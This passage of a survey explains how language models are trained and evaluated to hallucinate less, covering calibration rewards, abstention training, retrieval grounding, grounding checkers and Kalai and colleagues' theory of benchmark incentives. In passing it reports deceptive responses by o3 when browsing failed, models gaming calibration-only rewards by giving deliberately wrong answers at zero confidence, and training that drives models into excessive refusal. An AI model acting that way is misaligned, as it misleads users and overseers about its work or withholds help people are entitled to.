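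Xiong and colleagues were less favourable in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), which found that models are overconfident when they state their confidence. The two studies are compatible, since a stated number can be better than the agreement among samples and still be too high. *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience* (2024) adds that prompting for confidence works poorly on problems that need a lot of reasoning.

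Smaller models seem to need training even more. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten openly available models to state their chance of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. The correlation between stated chance and actual accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. Part of the gain may come from the change of format, because the trained models gave their confidence through an added numerical output instead of in words.

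### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

The simplest training method shows the model examples of the desired behaviour. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning encourages guessing because every training question comes with a confident answer, including questions about facts the model never learned. Their remedy takes the model's knowledge into account:

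1. The model answers every question in the training set once.
2. Software compares the answers with the right ones and sorts the questions into "certain" (right) and "uncertain" (wrong).
3. Each training example shows the question and the right answer, then asks whether the model is sure. Examples from the certain set end with "I am sure" and the rest with "I am unsure".
4. The model trains on these examples in the usual way.

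After training, the model answers and then reports whether it is sure. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes another common version, in which the training target for an uncertain question is "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the training questions without using the right answers. The model answered each question ten times, and the half of the questions whose answers had the highest entropy became the uncertain set. They compared the resulting model with an ordinarily fine-tuned one that answered each question ten times at inference time, using the share of answers that matched the most common one as its confidence. They scored both by average precision, which is roughly the average share of right answers as one goes down the list from most to least confident.

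The model that had learned from sampling did better than the one that sampled while answering in all 12 combinations of model and test set. With Meta's LLaMA-13B, its average precision was 80.9 against 69.1 on factual questions from unfamiliar subjects, and 72.7 against 70.1 on unfamiliar exam subjects. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, since estimating uncertainty directly on the test question ought to be more accurate. But the trained model also answered more questions correctly, which raises average precision even if its confidence is no better at ranking answers. Ten votes also allow only a few levels of confidence, so many answers tie. The comparison is encouraging for training, but it doesn't establish that trained confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than sampling does.

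Meta described a related procedure for its own models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several responses to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each response is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it judge whether each response is informative.
6. If the responses are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, which becomes training data.

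Meta's procedure samples repeatedly, but it checks the answers against the passage, so it can catch an error the model makes consistently and assign the question a refusal. Sorting by entropy, as in the second version of R-Tuning, would put the same question in the certain set because the answers agree. Meta's procedure can only check facts that appear in the passages, so the model must generalize from these examples to decline questions about anything else.

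### Rewarding a model for declining

Reinforcement learning lets the model try out responses instead of imitating examples. In the version most of these studies use, the model writes several responses to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The grader usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

*TruthRL* (2025) illustrates the problem with a group of two responses, one declining to answer and one containing a hallucination. Under the usual reward both score 0, so the model learns nothing from the difference. TruthRL instead uses the same points as the net score, giving 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average is then −0.5, so training makes declining more likely and hallucinating less likely.

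More generally, suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns r, and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. It beats declining when

$$p > \frac{r + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The rewards therefore set the cutoff. TruthRL's cutoff is 0.5. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) keeps the reward for declining at 0 and varies the penalty for a wrong answer, so a penalty of 5 puts the cutoff at 0.83 and a penalty of 100 puts it at 0.99. Just stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on the existing models the paper tested, which typically declined less than 1% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) confirms across several models and datasets that changing the reward for abstaining trades accuracy against hallucination.

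*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more extreme scheme in which declining earns as much as a right answer. By the formula above, the cutoff is 1, so a model could get the full reward by declining every question. In practice, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of questions on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper's explanation is that keeping the right answers and replacing the doubtful ones with refusals changes the model's existing behaviour least. If so, the outcome depends heavily on how much the training lets the model's behaviour change, which the reward doesn't control.

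### Rewarding accurate confidence

An abstention reward teaches the model only whether its chance of being right is above the cutoff. To teach it whether that chance is 55% or 95%, developers can use a proper scoring rule, which grades probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. A well-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

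Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this score with the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

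If a model states confidence q, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, the scores are 0.19 and −0.01.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[R] &= p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 \\
&= 2pq - q^2 \\
&= p^2 - (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}
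$$

The last term penalizes the model for stating any confidence other than p. It is zero when q = p, which leaves an expected reward of p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Developers lose this second property if they reward only calibration, because a model can then get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. They also show that the reward for a right answer must be large enough to outweigh what the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. For the Brier score, a reward of 1 is just enough.

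Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, no finite reward for right answers can ensure that an honest attempt always earns more than a deliberate error, because the score's penalties have no upper limit. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, an attempt with a 30% chance of success and honestly stated confidence earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. The error earns more whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. In a guessing game that Damani and colleagues designed to be highly uncertain, the model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while the model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse this way and was only slightly worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement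 learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives more general conditions under which a model cannot gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, "correctness reward" is ordinary training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

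| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
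| Abstention reward (1, 0.5, 0) | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, it had the best calibration and ranking of any method tested. The comparison with the abstention reward is less fair, because the researchers told that model never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which it had not learned to do. None of the methods compared answers across repeated samples, so we can't tell from the table whether RLCR would beat semantic entropy.

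RLCR also improved calibration in other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.20 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.48 for the correctness reward. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.17 and 0.29. RLCR also improved calibration when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics instead, but accuracy on other subjects was 50.9%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness reward.

The model trained with RLCR used 249 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 after ordinary training, but still far fewer than ten ordinary answers would take. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose only to 0.09.

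The claim that a trained model can explain its doubts depends on the quality of its analyses. In the mathematics experiment, these were mostly generic and rarely mentioned particular steps. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

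Two more recent methods build on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR from a single answer to a distribution over several answers.

### Too many refusals, unfamiliar questions and misread phrases

Critics of abstention training worry that it makes models decline too much. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose a model gets only 20% of questions right early in training. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, an attempt earns −0.6 on average, so refusals spread quickly. Once every response in a group is a refusal, all the scores are equal, so no response beats the average and learning stops before the model can find answers it might have reached with more practice. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap".

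One reply is to adjust the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first measures how often a version that never declines gets each question right. If that version is right 80% of the time, declining earns only 0.2. A second term corrects the reward when the model declines too often or too rarely across a batch of questions. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward using the several responses the model already produces for each question during training. They report the best abstention scores in five of six categories of the AbstentionBench benchmark, with no loss of accuracy, but their method beat a fixed reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets.

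RLCR avoids the trap in a different way. If a model attempts an answer and accurately states its probability p of being correct, its average reward is p², which is never less than the 0 it would get for a non-answer with zero confidence. Training therefore still encourages the model to attempt answers, and the operator can choose the confidence cutoff after training, as with a detector.

Tests of abstention can miss excessive refusal. Zhang and colleagues report that, after R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B declined about 96% to 98% of the questions in three sets, but these sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

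Poor transfer to new subjects is a harder problem. R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in only four of six tests on unfamiliar subjects. RLCR's average ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A good average calibration score can also be a coincidence. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly every question in every dataset, and it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because all the models were right about 90% of the time there. Yax and colleagues find that on unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence mainly follows how consistently the model answers.

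The usual reply is to train on more varied questions. This partly worked for Kadavath and colleagues. They added three other kinds of question to the training data, none from the school mathematics set, and their model's AUROC on that set rose from 0.62 to 0.75. But the model also went from mostly underconfident on these problems to overconfident. Broader training seems to improve ranking more reliably than calibration, so an operator would still need to check the model's confidence scores on questions like those users ask.

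Finally, users may misunderstand how confident the model is. Tian and colleagues asked models to choose from phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". They converted each phrase into a probability using either what 123 survey respondents took it to mean or how often the model had been right when it used the phrase. Using the model's record gave a lower calibration error in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4 on science questions, the error was 0.148 with the survey's probabilities and 0.028 with those based on the model's record. A reader who takes "likely" in its everyday sense can therefore misjudge how often the model is right, even if the model uses the word consistently.

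Numbers avoid the problem of interpreting phrases, and Tian and colleagues found that models expressed confidence at least as well in numbers as in words. But *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another calibration method, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, one in ten answers marked "90% sure" is false, and readers can't tell from the number which ones are false.

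## The case for grounding answers in retrieved sources

There are two reasons to ground answers in retrieved sources. A link to a source gives the reader something to check, which a stated confidence does not, and a model's uncertainty about a fact matters less if the system can look the fact up.

Looking things up can greatly improve a model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) puts the same model's accuracy with web search at 95.1%. That is near the maximum expected score, since an estimated 3% of the test is faulty.

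### From a question to a checked answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes as finding the appropriate information and inserting it into the model's prompt. A full system has four steps:

1. Decide whether to search. Some systems search for every question, and others leave the choice to the model.
2. Retrieve passages from the web or from a private collection, such as a company's manuals.
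3. Write an answer from those passages, with a citation for each claim.
4. Check each claim against the passages, and remove, correct or flag the ones they don't support.

A model that decides when to search has to notice what it doesn't know, which is the problem grounding was supposed to make less important. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline to answer about the invented items and guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because the training data contains a little about the real items. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure could therefore skip the search when it is most needed. An operator could use a sampling-based detector and search whenever the samples disagree, or could search every time and accept the cost of the extra searches.

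The third step can fail even when the right document is in the prompt. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% on questions answered from memory, 77.7% on questions with web search, and 69.6% on grounding, which tests whether a response keeps to a supplied document.

The fourth step resembles sampling-based detection, since both depend on whether one text supports another. A sampling-based detector tests whether the model would give the same answer again, while a grounding checker tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer. A grounding checker can therefore catch errors that the model repeats. If a model always gives the wrong target for sotorasib, the checker can catch the mistake using a document that gives the right one. If the document covers only the drug's side effects, though, the checker should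 flag even the right answer, because nothing in the document supports it.

### Checkers that cloud companies sell

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell grounding checks to businesses that build chatbots. The customer supplies an answer and some source texts, and the service checks whether the texts support the answer.

Google's version, described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, treats each sentence as one claim and passes it only if the sources support all of it. "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails because the date is wrong, even though the founders are right. The service returns citations for the sentences that pass and a score from 0 to 1 that roughly estimates the share of claims with support. Google says the check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every response.

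Amazon's version gives each response one score for grounding in the source and another for relevance to the question, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. Suppose the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score. The customer sets a minimum for each score, and the service can block any response that falls below either. In the default tier, even a reasonable inference lowers the grounding score if the source doesn't state it.

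Microsoft's version has a fast mode, which returns a true-or-false result and marks the unsupported text, and a slower mode that adds explanations. The tool can also rewrite the answer to match the sources. In the September 2024 preview covered by Microsoft's *Quickstart*, explanations and rewriting also use the customer's own copy of GPT-4o, which takes more time and costs more money.

The basic check therefore needs one answer and at most one extra request, whereas semantic entropy typically needs ten further answers and then comparisons between them. AWS can run the check as part of the request that generates the answer. The three companies don't document how many models run behind each request, so the number of requests is only a rough guide to the computation involved. The search also requires computation of its own.

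### GPT-5 with and without the web

OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when it relies on memory, because many programs that use the model don't give it access to the web. OpenAI focused especially on complex, open-ended factual questions. The GPT-5 system card mainly covers gpt-5-main, a fast successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, a successor to o3 that reasons at length before it answers.

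For the first test, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let all the models browse. A grading model with web access checked the responses for minor and major factual errors. The results are in the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
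| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A model can avoid errors by saying less, so the last column shows the number of correct claims per response. That number fell by only about 6% from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, so brevity explains little of the improvement. It fell by 13% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, where accuracy improved less.

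Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans missed. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 4.8% and 22.0% is probably too large to come from grading mistakes. That gap doesn't measure the benefit of browsing, since o3 could browse too.

A second test did measure that, using public prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. o3 listed the relevant factual claims in each response. Other runs of o3 then checked the claims in batches of up to ten, searching the web up to three times per claim, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The table shows the percentage of incorrect claims, combining OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate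 (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI gives no figures with browsing for the last two models.

| Model | LongFact concepts, web off / on | LongFact objects, web off / on | FActScore biographies, web off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 / 0.7 | 1.4 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 1.0 |
| o3 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.9 / 5.1 | 24.2 / 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 / 3.1 | 9.6 / 4.1 | 37.7 / 5.1 |
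| gpt-5-main | 0.8 / – | 1.3 / – | 6.9 / – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 / – | 1.1 / – | 5.6 / – |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of names and dates that a model may never have learned properly. It made much less difference on general concepts, where o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did slightly worse with web access than without it.

Training seems to have mattered at least as much as browsing. On all three sets of prompts, a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect without the web than o3's were with it. But comparing it with o3 exaggerates the progress, because the older GPT-4o, also without the web, did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking on LongFact. Some of the improvement since o3 therefore only corrected a weakness that GPT-4o didn't have. The grading may also favour browsing, because a model and a grader that both search the web can rely on the same mistaken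 page.

The card's SimpleQA results are for models that have no web access and must answer a particular question instead of choosing which facts to mention. OpenAI again uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model, without web | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 |
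| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −8 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | −20 |

The mini version of gpt-5-thinking learned to decline about half the questions, and its error rate was about a third of o4-mini's. The full version rarely declined and was wrong 40% of the time. Training a model to abstain can turn wrong answers into "I don't know", but answering 95.1% of questions correctly required search.

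### Real sources that don't support the claim

SimpleQA questions have short answers that are often easy to find. Fan and colleagues built a harder benchmark, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

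In the first three fields, Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims per response. Their software looked for each cited source, read the full text where it could (including PDFs), and checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. Earlier checkers often read only the snippets on a search results page, so they could miss details in a table or footnote. For coding, a whole response failed if it used a package or function that doesn't exist.

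The table gives the percentage of claims, or of coding responses, that failed. Both models date from late 2025.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no web search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no web search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
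| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

These rates are much higher than those in the GPT-5 card, but they are based on a stricter definition of hallucination, which includes true claims with the wrong citation. A model without web access also has to recall its citations from memory, which models do badly. In a separate test of academic citations, GPT-5 got 39% wrong when offline, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. Comparing each model's two rows is more useful. Search helped a great deal on research and medicine, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions or Claude on coding.

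On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also measured bad references and unsupported content separately. Search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still went beyond what their sources supported. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that had a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%.

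Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, and this may account for much of the gap between them. Automatic checking of such claims is also imperfect. The HalluHard software's judgements about content matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

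This weakens the argument that a citation gives the user something to check. The user can still check the citation, but confirming only that the paper exists will miss the more common error. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a claim cites a real paper on SimpleQA and describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time.

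On the tasks that required citations, error rates also rose in later turns of the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. On coding tasks, error rates fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

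### Wrong sources and missing ones

A grounding checker can also make a right answer wrong. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the chatbot answers 5%. The only source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024, so the checker changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the original answer was correct and the new one is outdated. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current, and The Decoder reports that the company promises better consistency with the sources, not perfect accuracy.

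Sometimes the search fails. To test how models respond, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which it had trained with rewards for responses admitting that a task couldn't be completed. In ChatGPT conversations, however, gpt-5-thinking omitted citations that its instructions required more often than o3 did. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite.

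Other questions have no answer in any document, or rest on a false premise. On AbstentionBench, which includes many such questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3. If no page gives Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, more searching won't find it. A grounding checker could flag an invented date as unsupported, but it would also flag a correct date recalled from memory.

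## The case for changing how evaluations score guesses

When a search finds no answer, a model must either guess or decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang did the work at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala is at Georgia Tech. They released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment in April 2026.

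"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a mathematical explanation of why pretraining produces false statements. It also claims that evaluations discourage developers from removing them. The two claims are largely independent, so a reader can accept the mathematics and still doubt that evaluations have much influence on developers.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues show why a model trained only on true text will generally still write some false text, by relating writing text to classifying it as valid or invalid.

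Take a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The training text contains no errors. The classification test draws half its items from the same source as the training text and half at random from E. The pretrained model serves as the classifier. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

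$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") is the share of test items the classifier gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, compares how much probability the model and the training source give to the texts the classifier accepts.

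The proof looks at the two mistakes a classifier can make:

- It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It rejects a valid text. Suppose that such texts make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. The model must also give about 30% of its probability to rejected texts, to within δ. The valid ones among them can hold at most |V|/|E|, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

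The factor of two arises because half the texts in the test are valid and half are errors. The proof doesn't depend on models writing one word at a time, although Wei Xing, in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, attributes the factor to mistakes accumulating from word to word.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

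A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, because the theory counts abstentions as valid. The bound permits this because the model's δ is large, since it gives all its probability to a text that the training source may rarely contain. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining doesn't lead to such models. If we multiply the probability of every accepted text by a factor s and rescale the total to 1, δ is the absolute value of the training loss's slope at s = 1. Unless δ is zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss, so training should make δ small.

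A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and the theory implies that a model that never hallucinates must lack this calibration on facts it can't learn. But this kind of calibration concerns the probabilities a model assigns to whole texts, so the same model could still be well calibrated in the confidence it states about its answers.

The theorem makes hallucinations inevitable only for calibrated pretrained models, although Live Science describes them as mathematically inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and output "I don't know" for the rest. In a talk presenting their work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

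### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most useful for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, drawn at random from equally likely possibilities and independently of other questions. They also assume that each answer can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains only right answers and abstentions.

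The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, or 364 for a birthday. Roughly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

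The errors need not be about the people mentioned once, since a model can memorize a fact it has seen once. Singletons matter because they indicate how much the training text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are about people who appear only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will be about somebody new, whose birthday the model can't learn from the training text. Kalai and colleagues make this precise in a supplementary proof by treating the unseen answers as if they were picked at random after training. This change of order makes no difference because those answers are independent of the training text, so no training method could have learned them.

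The bound is close to the best possible. A model that memorizes every answer it sees, and guesses evenly when it has seen none, is calibrated and has an error rate of about sr. With less data, though, the bound is loose. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 19% with a billion training examples but only 8% with a million.

Facts that appear only once in the training text explain only some hallucinations. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory because the text repeats them often. But publications also tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, and models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give a similar explanation for mistakes in counting letters. In each of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3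 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process chunks of words instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out in its reasoning, correctly counted one. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text, but the theory leaves these out by assuming that the text contains none.

Another criticism, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The newer theorem avoids this problem by defining errors separately from the training text, so a true statement can be valid even if no document contains it.

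### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, but most evaluations give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about which answer is right. They assume that the list of plausible answers is finite and that at least one answer on it would earn the point. The probabilities of the answers being right then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while declining always scores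 zero.

A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know scores an average of 2.7 points and gives the reader about 997 false dates, yet it ranks above a model that declines all 1,000 questions and scores zero. The proof also covers models that search the web, since they face the same choice between guessing and declining when a search fails.

### Penalizing errors and stating the penalty

An evaluation can remove this incentive by subtracting L points for each wrong answer. An answer then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, so, as with the training rewards described earlier, it beats declining when

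$$p > t = \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

With L = 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%. (The preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which is a slip, as its own formula gives 3.)

Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, then subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give models the version that rewards abstention because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

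Penalizing errors is an old idea. India's engineering entrance exams do it, and the American SAT once did. For language models, Kalai and colleagues also propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question itself. They propose using these rubrics in the main benchmarks that developers already report, instead of creating more hallucination tests.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right penalty depends on how the model is used. If an evaluation hides the penalty, it favours whichever model happens to be about as cautious as that penalty requires, and no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always right. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it declines to answer, so one model can do best at every penalty.

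The reason to change the main benchmarks is that abstaining lowers a model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with the habit of starting every response with "Certainly". A developer can correct that habit with a single test, since dropping the word hardly affects any other score. But a model that declines to guess loses points on every benchmark that counts only right answers, and one hallucination test can't make up for those losses.

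Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues note that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model could get a perfect calibration score by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, as it could in training that rewards only calibration.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that four well-known leaderboards used in June 2025. Nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. They cover science, mathematics, reasoning, programming and following instructions.

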